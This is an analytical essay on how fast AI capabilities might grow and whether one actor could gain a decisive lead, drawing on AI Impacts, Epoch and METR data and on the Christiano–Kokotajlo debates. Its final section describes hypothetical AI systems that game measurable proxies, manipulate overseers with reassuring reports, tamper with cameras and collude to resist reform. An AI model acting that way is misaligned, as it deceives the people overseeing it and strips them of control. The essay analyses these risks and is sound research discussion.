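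Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and fifteen contained one of more than a century. The researchers counted 88 jumps and traced them to 63 events. Many trends were too noisy or sparse for a jump to mean much, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century.

| Development | Measure | Jump, in years of past progress |
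|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |
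| Eli Whitney's cotton gin | Cotton ginned per person per day | 10 to 25, on poor data |
| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | Under 10 |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition program | Share of images labelled wrongly | Under 10 |

The researchers looked for trends with jumps, so their counts are at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. Even so, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Clear jumps of more than a century accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend, so the 2018 page's description of the base rate as "extremely low" looks somewhat overstated.

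However, jumps were much more frequent in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per unit of weight than older explosives, but they were not clearly cheaper for the same effect, though the evidence on this is weak. So a technology can improve suddenly in one respect without a similar jump in overall value.

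The measured size of a jump also depends on the shape of the trend line. The figure of 400 years for the *Great Eastern* assumes that ship size grew exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity as a fixed date approaches. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

Some jumps happened because steady progress crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that record-breaking liners would not average across the Atlantic until 1909. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The record for crossing the ocean jumped, although aeroplanes had been improving for years. Someone who followed their speed and range could have predicted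 the jump.

Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, people who see a jump should expect faster progress afterwards.

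Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years' progress. Chess ratings rose very smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered just two years. This is too little data to show that AI progresses smoothly.

### Whether AI would be an exception

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that AI was more likely than other technologies to advance in a sudden jump. Several of them, including the comparison with chimpanzees, also appear in Christiano's essay. The group found none convincing, but considered the question open and listed what would change its mind about most of the arguments.

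One argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence might be a single simple algorithm, which researchers could discover in one step. Evolution seems to have found intelligence fairly quickly, and some people suspect that a large class of intellectual work requires little beyond the thinking needed to play Go. AI Impacts called this argument weak because jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. It would have found the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

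The group also considered the possibility that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already the right algorithm and only needed more hardware. This is closer to what has happened since, and the gains from hardware have been fairly smooth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each tenfold increase in training compute has added a roughly constant amount to a broad index of capability.

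Another argument is that a new technology sometimes "starts high". The first aeroplane, for example, was forty feet wide, though it could not go far or fast. The first AGI might likewise be impressive from the start in some way that matters. AI Impacts replied that an important advance would also show up in some older and broader measure. If an AI suddenly had a trait that could revolutionise the economy, for instance, its owners would suddenly become better at turning resources into profit. The group thought it unlikely that any technology starts high on an interesting measure, but would have reconsidered given a counterexample or historical evidence that valuable technologies tend to start high.

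An AI that can replace a person must be good enough at every part of the job, so it will probably be far better than the person at some parts. By the time a self-driving car is safe in all conditions, it may be extremely good at spotting bicycles, and bicycle safety might jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts thought it had answered this argument for sudden jumps by pointing out that the same unevenness should appear whenever one process replaces another, and that people can use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with navigation software. But some strengths can't be used early, since a human driver can't borrow a computer's reaction speed. The group would have reconsidered if it had learned of a historical pattern of such jumps that it had missed, or of special reasons to expect them in AI.

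AI Impacts had also heard that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system, but it had not investigated the claim. It said it would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI research had produced at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure people were already trying to improve. It would consider a sudden rise on a measure nobody had worked on much weaker evidence.

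The group's reply to the argument from thresholds was more theoretical. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, perhaps until such a gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. Bullet speed might therefore jump without a jump in value for money. The reply depends on people seeing the threshold in advance, which is plausible for bullets but less so for dangerous AI abilities that nobody is trying to create.

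### AI benchmarks since 2024

The broadest current record of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from scores on dozens of tests. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130. OpenAI's o1-mini, released that September, scored 136.6. It was one of the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering.

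Before April 2024 the best score had been rising by about 8 points a year, a rate that would have added a little under 2 points over those twelve weeks. It actually rose 6.6 points, which put o1-mini about seven months ahead of the old trend. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini's score is 133 to 138, or about two to nine months ahead. By December, o1 had raised the record to 142.7, about thirteen months ahead. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a model to beat the trend by 80 points.

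Progress did speed up. Epoch puts growth at about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly double the earlier pace, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Grace found that changes of pace usually came with jumps, but here the pace nearly doubled with a jump of only about a year's progress.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 look very different. The test consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. In September, the best score with the same standard testing software was 62.7%.

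AI Impacts' method cannot give a sensible size for this rise, because the test was new and had no earlier trend. If AI systems were treated as having climbed from zero to 0.5% over the six years since GPT-3, the September score would be more than seven hundred years ahead of that trend. The rise is more like the scooter factory's first day than the record for crossing the Atlantic. It also does not meet the condition AI Impacts set in its discussion of AlphaZero, because developers had not spent years working on this particular test.

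A test's scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. If a puzzle takes a hundred correct moves in a row, a system that gets each move right 95% of the time will finish about 0.6% of such puzzles, while one that gets each move right 99.5% of the time will finish about 61%. The error rate has fallen tenfold, which could take several ordinary improvements, but the score has risen a hundredfold. An index that combines many tests will usually look smoother, because scores on different tests rise sharply at different times.

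The broad index is the better guide to whether one developer has leapt far ahead in general ability, and it shows no large jump. But safety can also depend on particular abilities. If a company treats a model as harmless because it cannot yet do some dangerous task, a rise in that ability like the one on ARC-AGI-3 would leave the company only months to change its precautions.

AI Impacts measured jumps in years because it needed a unit that would work for bridges, ships and chess programs, but this also makes jumps in AI sound smaller than they are. A year of progress in bridge building changes little, whereas a year of AI progress now adds about 15 points to the index, more than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. A one-year lead is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it could still matter a lot if the rest of the takeoff lasted only two years.

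### Feedback in AI research

In 2018 AI Impacts doubted that an intelligence explosion would produce anything like a jump. It argued that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate the world. It said the argument for a jump could be strong if quantitative models of the relationships involved suggested very fast growth. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published such a model. They asked whether AI progress could keep speeding up if the number of researchers and computer chips stayed fixed, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

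The main loop in their model has three steps. Better AI makes research more productive. More productive research makes algorithms more efficient, so that developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. More efficient algorithms then produce better AI. The loop sustains itself if an improvement comes back at least as large as it started:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per gain in efficiency > 1

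The authors estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have roughly tripled every year. From the relationship between training compute and Epoch's index, they estimate the last term at about 6.5. One extra index point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% for the loop to return a full point (0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1).

They have almost no direct evidence of how much it does. As a rough check, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic engineers using a recent Claude model reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), so each point put into the loop yields a little over half a point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high,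 but that the gain per point is increasing. They conclude that the acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so soon.

Even a loop that passes the test might later fall below the threshold. If AI improves only one of two processes that each use half the computing power, the total needed can fall by at most half. Experiments could also become a bottleneck, since they used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and a cleverer researcher may still have to wait for results. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of growth for this reason.

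On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but was very uncertain of that figure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

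Two years of progress in one year puts Anthropic about a year ahead of its old trend. That lead is far too small to count as a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, and Anthropic's models gained it over twelve months, not in a single advance. It also does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic was still adding resources. But it is much stronger evidence of a working feedback loop than anything available in 2018.

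The estimate also depends on how the benchmarks are analysed and which models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and only 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a steady trend with one step in it, but that this interpretation fails once unreleased internal models are added. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the loop will keep strengthening. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding.

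METR gave further reasons for caution. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would like.

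Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a doubling of research productivity would indicate a self-sustaining loop if the newer model scored less than about five index points higher (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

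Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

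### World output

Christiano's doubling test concerns the whole economy. In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Kokotajlo examined how unusual a failure of the test would be. He looked for any past period in which output doubled without having previously doubled within a period four times as long.

He found two cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within four thousand years. It probably also met the condition between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, but records from that time are sparse. Even the Industrial Revolution did not meet the condition, so it counts as a slow takeoff by this standard. A fast takeoff would be very unusual, though not unprecedented.

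Economic data so far show no sign of either kind of takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues describe AI's measured contribution to output as small compared with its abilities. One possible reason is that AI may improve fastest at narrow tasks with checkable answers, such as optimising algorithms, which could speed up AI research but do little for most other work. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years.

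## Whether gradual progress means many powerful systems

AI could improve without any sudden jump and still leave one company or country in control. Suppose one firm's AI gets 10% better every month and its nearest rival is always three months behind. The leader's AI is then always about a third better than its rival's (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). That lead might bring a translation business a few extra customers, but it could matter much more to an army.

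Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI comes before every very powerful one, but the same firm could make both. To conclude that gradual progress will leave power spread over many systems, one also has to assume that rivals stay close behind the leader, that designs pass from one developer to another, and that nobody can turn a short lead into dominance.

Matthew Barnett, a LessWrong writer, made a similar point in an October 2019 post on misconceptions about continuous takeoff. Rifles improved a little each decade, but countries that could manufacture them still conquered many that could not.

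### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gave the most detailed picture of advanced AI without a single dominant system. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, published the report in January 2019 at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, after circulating parts of it for two years. He thought writers on superintelligence had been too quick to imagine a mind with goals of its own. Most AI in use at the time provided a service, such as translating text or recognising images. Drexler expected the range of services to grow until AI could do practically any task at a superhuman level, and called the result "comprehensive AI services".

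Translation was his main example of a service that could be very powerful and safe. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry. But its job would be to turn one text into another, and engineers who wanted it to be good and cheap would train it to use all its computing power for translation.

Drexler's model also treats AI development as a collection of services. One program might suggest designs, another might test them, and a third might monitor the finished product. As these tools improved, AI research would go faster and produce better tools, so the model allows for an intelligence explosion. But the improvement would happen across a whole industry, and no single program would have to rewrite itself.

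It would therefore be hard for one AI system to take control. Drexler expected any one system to be less capable than the rest of the world's AI, which would include systems of about the same strength that people could use to check it. He also objected to Bostrom's use of the word "superpower". By Bostrom's definition, an AI has a hacking superpower only if it is a much better hacker than the rest of civilisation combined. An AI could be far better than any human hacker and still lack this superpower, because equally good AI might be defending the world's computers.

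Drexler thought a well-prepared world could even live safely alongside superintelligent systems with bad goals. People would use AI services to simulate attacks and design defences, then put surveillance and security in place before anyone built such a system. He offered this as a sketch and left open how rival governments would agree to it. The plan also requires the defenders to get superhuman help before the attackers do.

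Drexler thought people could stay competitive without handing their most important decisions to AI. A missile-defence system has to react faster than a person can, but a general choosing a strategy usually has time to compare the options an AI suggests. On this view, how people choose to use AI becomes a larger part of the problem, and Drexler warned that AI services could help people with harmful aims. He did not dismiss the older worry, because he thought connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and people might deliberately build AI with open-ended goals such as making as much money as possible. One critic considered this last possibility a serious gap in the model, since an AI that earns money without supervision would be enormously valuable to its owner.

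A world of many AI services could still have very few owners. Drexler described how a carmaker can collect driving data from its entire fleet, train better software in one place and send it to every car, so that one company controls how perhaps a million cars behave. He accepted that something similar could happen in AI research. If progress accelerated steeply and depended on private tools, the leader might get far ahead of everyone else, perhaps far enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage. His model describes how AI systems might divide up work, and it is compatible with almost any distribution of power among their owners.

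Companies now train large general models and adapt each one to many tasks, which also differs from what many readers of the report imagined. Another critic took it to suggest a separate model, trained from scratch, for every task in the economy. Today, a legal assistant and a coding assistant may look like different services but run on the same model, so a fault in that model could affect both.

### Hanson on lumpiness

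In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) compared fears about AI with an older fear about capitalism. Marx and Engels had predicted that a monopolist would dominate each industry and that the monopolists would then merge into a few firms that ran everything. Hanson likened this prediction to the common expectation that wars will naturally end with one empire ruling the world. Neither has happened, although some industries have become very concentrated.

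Hanson thought the chance that one AI developer would pull far ahead depended on how "lumpy" progress was. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, explains lumpiness as the extent to which AI advances through a few big improvements rather than a steady series of small ones. Hanson thought that most academic research, including AI research, was not very lumpy, and AlphaGo Zero did not change his mind. He compared it to a very large earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

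When progress is less lumpy, with many small advances instead of a few big ones, one firm is less likely to get far ahead by luck. Suppose there are two equally good firms, and each advance is equally likely to come from either. If powerful AI requires four big advances, the chance that the same firm will make all four is 12.5%. If it requires a hundred small ones, the chance that either firm will make 60 or more is only about 6%.

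This assumes that making one advance does not help a firm make the next. If it does, a firm could build a large lead from small improvements, which is roughly what Yudkowsky argued against Hanson in 2008. A firm could also pull ahead by having far more computer chips. Low lumpiness therefore makes it unlikely that someone will take over the world with one brilliant idea, but it does not rule out the slower kind of concentration that Marx and Engels had in mind.

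In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson also argued that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later. Waiting would be dangerous if AI were likely to arrive suddenly and in one place, but he did not expect that. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and Bergal suspected that this explained much of his disagreement with people who worried about AI.

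### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

In August 2019, Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if Christiano was right about takeoff. He started from Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. On that assumption, he put the chance that some project or AI would become able to take over the world at 30% or more.

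Kokotajlo's argument began with military history. By 1860, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete, and later ships soon made those obsolete too. He thought that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. He guessed, for example, that if all of 1939 Germany had been moved back to 1910, it would have had roughly a 90% chance of defeating the rest of the world.

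One reader replied that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because Germany in 1939 relied on supplies that the rest of the world could not have provided in 1910. The same reader noted that when the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, it faced forces whose serious weapons mostly dated from the 1980s, and still failed politically. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have captured western Europe before its supplies ran out. But the examples show that a technological lead helps less without the industry to sustain it, or when the aim is to govern a country as well as defeat its army.

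If a thirty-year technological lead was once enough, a much shorter lead could be enough when progress is faster. Thirty years of progress at the old pace would take three years at ten times that pace, one year at thirty times, and less than four months at a hundred times. So at thirty times the old pace, a company one year ahead of its rivals would have the equivalent of a thirty-year lead. Leads of several months to a few years are common among technology companies today.

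Kokotajlo then argued that secrecy could keep one project ahead of a world that was producing far more ideas. If the rest of the world publishes ninety ideas while one company makes ten discoveries and keeps them to itself, the company can use all hundred, while everyone else can use only ninety.

Secrets leak, but he doubted that spying would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading, but secrets are much harder to keep across a whole economy than within one company, and an AI company might have to keep its secrets for only a few years. He thought investors or a parent company could support the company in the meantime, as Google's parent company was then doing with DeepMind.

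Christiano thought a company that hoarded its discoveries would fall behind. It would earn less than competitors that sold theirs, and it would still need chips, energy, data and other people's software. If AI were transforming the economy, growth would also be so fast that a company relying on last year's investment would soon be poor by comparison. A company would need a large share of the world's spending to own more computing power than everyone else combined, which would make it more like a coalition of states than a company.

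However, a company can sell the use of its technology while keeping the technology secret. One reader pointed out that Google sells the use of its search engine without revealing how it works. AI companies now similarly charge people to use a model but keep the model on their own computers. Kokotajlo also suggested that a government could fund a secret project by taxing the growing economy, so the project would not need to sell anything.

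Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Their disagreement was therefore mostly about companies. Another reader calculated that a project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 the size of the world economy and would have to double roughly seventeen times to match it. A large country might need only three doublings. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had conquered Mexico with a tiny fraction of its wealth and population, though he admitted he had not checked the figures.

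### Why leads shrink as progress speeds up

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake that he thought none of his critics had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the world produces ten important ideas a year, and a company is three years ahead because it has thirty ideas that nobody else has. If everyone starts working ten times as fast, its rivals can find thirty ideas in less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the company would need 300 secret ideas, as many as the world used to produce in thirty years. Kokotajlo had said that a shorter lead might be enough to dominate the world, but the same speedup would also shorten leads.

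If the whole world speeds up together, as Christiano expected, gaining a one-year lead when progress is thirty times faster is as hard as gaining a thirty-year lead at the old pace. That would be like building a working aeroplane in 1873, thirty years before the Wright brothers flew. Many people wanted to fly, but nobody managed anything close to that.

The mistake does not matter if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If each project's progress is proportional to the number of ideas it already has, a project that starts one year ahead stays one year ahead, and that year represents more and more progress as the pace increases. Kokotajlo compared this to two cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

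But most projects learn a lot from published work. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries that everyone can use, Kokotajlo wrote, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The first car gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. How much the lead shrinks therefore depends largely on how much of its progress the leader makes in private. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He gave no calculation for this figure.

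The outcome also depends on how quickly rivals can copy the leader. If AI makes research thirty times as fast but a rival still needs a year to steal a design, understand it and put it to use, the leader would make thirty ordinary years of progress in that time. If AI also makes copying thirty times as fast, the delay matters no more than it does now. Copying may well speed up less than research, because it often involves recruiting people, building data centres and getting permission. Kokotajlo expected this difference to make a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but did not know whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

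Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he kept his historical claim about thirty-year leads. He also thought he and Christiano had perhaps been talking past each other. Christiano was asking whether a company could outgrow or defeat the rest of the world, while Kokotajlo was imagining a company that was taken over by its own AI systems and then gained control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhand methods. Such a company would not need to be nearly as powerful as the United States, so competition among several strong companies would not necessarily prevent this.

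### Many systems merging into one

Power could also start out spread among many AI systems and become concentrated later. In *What failure looks like*, his 2019 account of how people might gradually lose control, Christiano assumed that many organisations would use AI for many purposes. A reader suggested that this spread of power might not last. Large human organisations waste effort because their members want different things and struggle to coordinate, but AI systems might be able to combine their goals or become copies of one another. A country that let all its AI-run companies merge could then outcompete countries that did not, and end up with one AI running its economy. That AI might eventually become strong enough to turn on everyone.

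Christiano thought such mergers would make the danger worse without changing its broad outline. He had also written that a faster takeoff would make AI less likely to be widely used before it became dangerous. In that case, he expected the same basic problems to appear inside one laboratory.

Drexler thought people could easily disrupt collusion between AI systems, partly by using systems with different designs and training and having some check others. That would be harder if most systems were adaptations of the same few models. Even without explicitly merging, thousands of copies with the same faulty goal could have much the same effect as one large system.

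### Evidence since 2023

Rivals have mostly stayed close to the leader. No model clearly surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since then the lead has changed more often. OpenAI's o1-mini overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet within twelve weeks, and Google has also led some major rankings. This suggests that several developers will have very capable systems at about the same time.

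But public rankings leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's most capable model in METR's 2026 assessment was unreleased, and the company kept much of METR's evidence from its competitors. Kokotajlo described this kind of secrecy, which means the leader could be further ahead of its rivals than it looks from outside.

Designs have sometimes spread quickly. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model with similar results in mathematics and programming. Anyone with enough computing power could download and run it. This counts against the idea that a company can keep an important advance to itself for years, though such rapid spread depends on at least one capable developer choosing to publish.

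At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, a four-month delay left rivals about five points behind, which was not very important. If AI progress became ten times as fast and rivals still took four months to catch up, they would be fifty points behind, or more than three years of progress at the current rate. Past delays are therefore a good guide to the future only if copying speeds up along with research.

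Computing power is much more concentrated than ideas. In a 2025 Epoch survey of AI supercomputers, about three-quarters of the capacity counted was in the United States and about 15% was in China, though the survey covered only part of the world's total. A rival that steals a model's design still needs the chips to run it on a large scale. One reader of Kokotajlo's post made a similar point about battleships. When a new design appeared, every country with good shipyards could switch to it and the race began again, but a country without shipyards could do little with the plans.

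The evidence points to a few powerful developers, rather than the single winner of Bostrom's argument or thousands of independent groups holding one another in check. It is weaker evidence on whether one of them could turn a short lead into dominance, since nobody has tried. The American companies that own most of this computing power compete with one another, which limits what any one of them can do. If the American government took control of their computers and staff, the situation would be much closer to the one case in which Christiano and Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive lead was plausible.

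## Losing control by optimising what can be measured

In Christiano's account, people could lose control without any company or country pulling far ahead. In Part I of *What failure looks like*, which he posted to LessWrong on 17 March 2019, organisations hand more and more decisions to systems that are very good at improving measurable results, and the measurements gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. Part II is about systems that seek influence. Christiano thought these would be the most important problems if researchers failed to achieve intent alignment, but that they would probably achieve enough of it to avoid catastrophe.

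### From useful measures to misleading ones

Christiano begins with the example of getting a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. A campaigner can try different messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because the answer depends on what kind of society he wants and whether Alice would help create it, which he may not find out for decades. Someone who wants to help Bob therefore can't rely on trial and error as the campaigner does, and has to understand what she is doing and why it should work.

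There is a similar gap between raising people's reported satisfaction with life and helping them live well, between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing what they actually control, and, for the police, between reducing reported crime and preventing crime.

Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap because it can search through far more strategies than a person can. Suppose one police tactic in a thousand reduces complaints by making people afraid to complain, and reduces them more than any honest tactic would. A police chief who tries ten tactics at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. A program that tries ten thousand will almost certainly find it, and will keep using it if its only objective is to reduce complaints.

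Law enforcement is one of Christiano's examples, and adding a few details to it shows the whole process. A city can't train an AI system to keep people safe, because nobody knows how to score safety well enough. But it can train the system to reduce complaints and raise the share of residents who say they feel safe. Christiano calls such substitute measures proxies, and at first they work well. The system sends patrols to streets where burglars have been active, burglaries fall, and residents complain less as a result. The city is pleased, so it lets the system handle complaints and write the reports that go to the mayor.

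As the simple improvements run out, it becomes easier to change the numbers than to make the streets safer. Christiano expected law enforcement eventually to lower complaints by hiding its failures, creating a false sense of security, and coercing and manipulating citizens. He also expected companies to profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and advisers to manipulate investors who tried to do good with their money into thinking they had succeeded.

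For a while, people can repair the damage. If one district stops complaining although its burglaries continue, the city can pay for an independent survey and forbid the system to discourage complaints. But as the systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out what has gone wrong without help, so they use AI for that too. The city might buy a second system to check the first. It would also have to judge the second system by something measurable, such as how much confidence councillors have in its reports, and the easiest way to raise their confidence might be to reassure them. Eventually, Christiano wrote, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would together oppose any large attempt at reform.

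People might never agree that they had lost control. Many would have a vague sense that something was wrong, and populist movements might demand reform without knowing what to change. Experts would disagree too, because people really would be getting richer for a while, and much of what the AI systems did would resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. In the city, complaints would be at a record low, and a critic would have little except anecdotes to counter that figure.

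Christiano did not expect AI systems to be killing people at this stage, which he thought might be brief. He told the researcher Carl Shulman that developers could probably train systems to avoid actions whose results people would find unacceptable on video. He expected the videos to still look fine after things had gone wrong, because the problem would involve facts too complicated for people to follow. Shulman asked why an AI would not tamper with the cameras, a danger Christiano had described elsewhere. Christiano replied that most ways of tampering would involve intermediate steps that a weaker AI could recognise, so training against bad results on video would fail only quite late.

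Something like the early part of this process has already happened without AI. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and which affects officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first, but officers also began to underreport crime and to target people of the same race and age as those who were committing it. In one year, New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. These figures come from a podcast and are only a rough guide, but the statistics seem to have exaggerated a large, real improvement.

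The manipulation of CompStat eventually came to light, but Clarke worried that an AI system doing the same thing would be harder to catch. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that such systems are easier to interpret than people. Another reader pointed out that one can ask a newspaper editor why she put a story on the front page, but it is hard to learn why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a particular post. Shah answered that he expected AI to be replacing individual workers, not whole institutions, while people could still prevent the failure, so an institution might stay about as easy to understand as it is now.

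### Why a state that slows down falls behind

Some governments might see the danger and restrict AI, but Christiano thought they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. If two countries start with equal output, and one grows by 10% a year while the other restricts AI and grows by 3%, the first will have nearly twice the output of the second after ten years (1.10¹⁰ ÷ 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.93). It can then afford a larger army, and companies and investors have good reason to move there. The cautious country has to choose between loosening its restrictions and accepting a weaker position. The faster country would probably also look more prosperous than it was, because making it look prosperous would be one of its AI systems' goals.

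The same pressure exists inside a country. Clarke imagines a police chief who realises that her department's crime-predicting software is unfair. If she stops using it, reported crime will probably rise, and her career will suffer. She and her colleagues might all prefer that no department used the software, but each does better by keeping it.

Clarke's historical examples make this part of the argument fairly convincing. Many archaeologists think early farmers were less healthy than the hunter-gatherers around them, though the evidence is disputed. But farming supported larger populations, and the larger groups displaced the smaller ones. In New Zealand, Māori tribes sold land to the British partly to get guns, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars of the early nineteenth century. Each tribe had good reason to trade, but the trade helped the British take over the country.

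However, competition also corrects some measurements. An army that only looks strong may lose its next war, and a country whose growth exists only on paper will struggle to build more tanks. Rival states therefore have good reason to check whether their weapons and factories work, but much less reason to check whether their citizens are actually safe or well informed, unless this affects the country's strength. So competition is more likely to produce powerful states that serve their people badly than states in which every number is false.

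States could escape this pressure by agreeing to slow down together. Clarke compares the problem to climate change, where countries have found it hard to limit emissions even though most would benefit if everyone did. An agreement on AI might be harder to reach, because governments would first have to agree that something was wrong while most of their statistics were improving.

### Whether AI could strengthen human judgement

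Shah expected people to solve the problem in Part I by default. He thought the argument assumed that human reasoning would stay about as powerful as it is now, even though people could use AI to improve it. A councillor who could not understand the police system's reports might ask an AI assistant to find the misleading ones and explain them to her. Christiano had himself been working on such methods.

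Shulman made the related objection that a world halfway between success and failure would be unstable. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to build better-aligned systems and to undo most of the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. If people had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything. A later critic argued that proxies are not very hard to repair in practice, citing YouTube, which first recommended videos that people clicked on and then changed its system to learn from their feedback as well.

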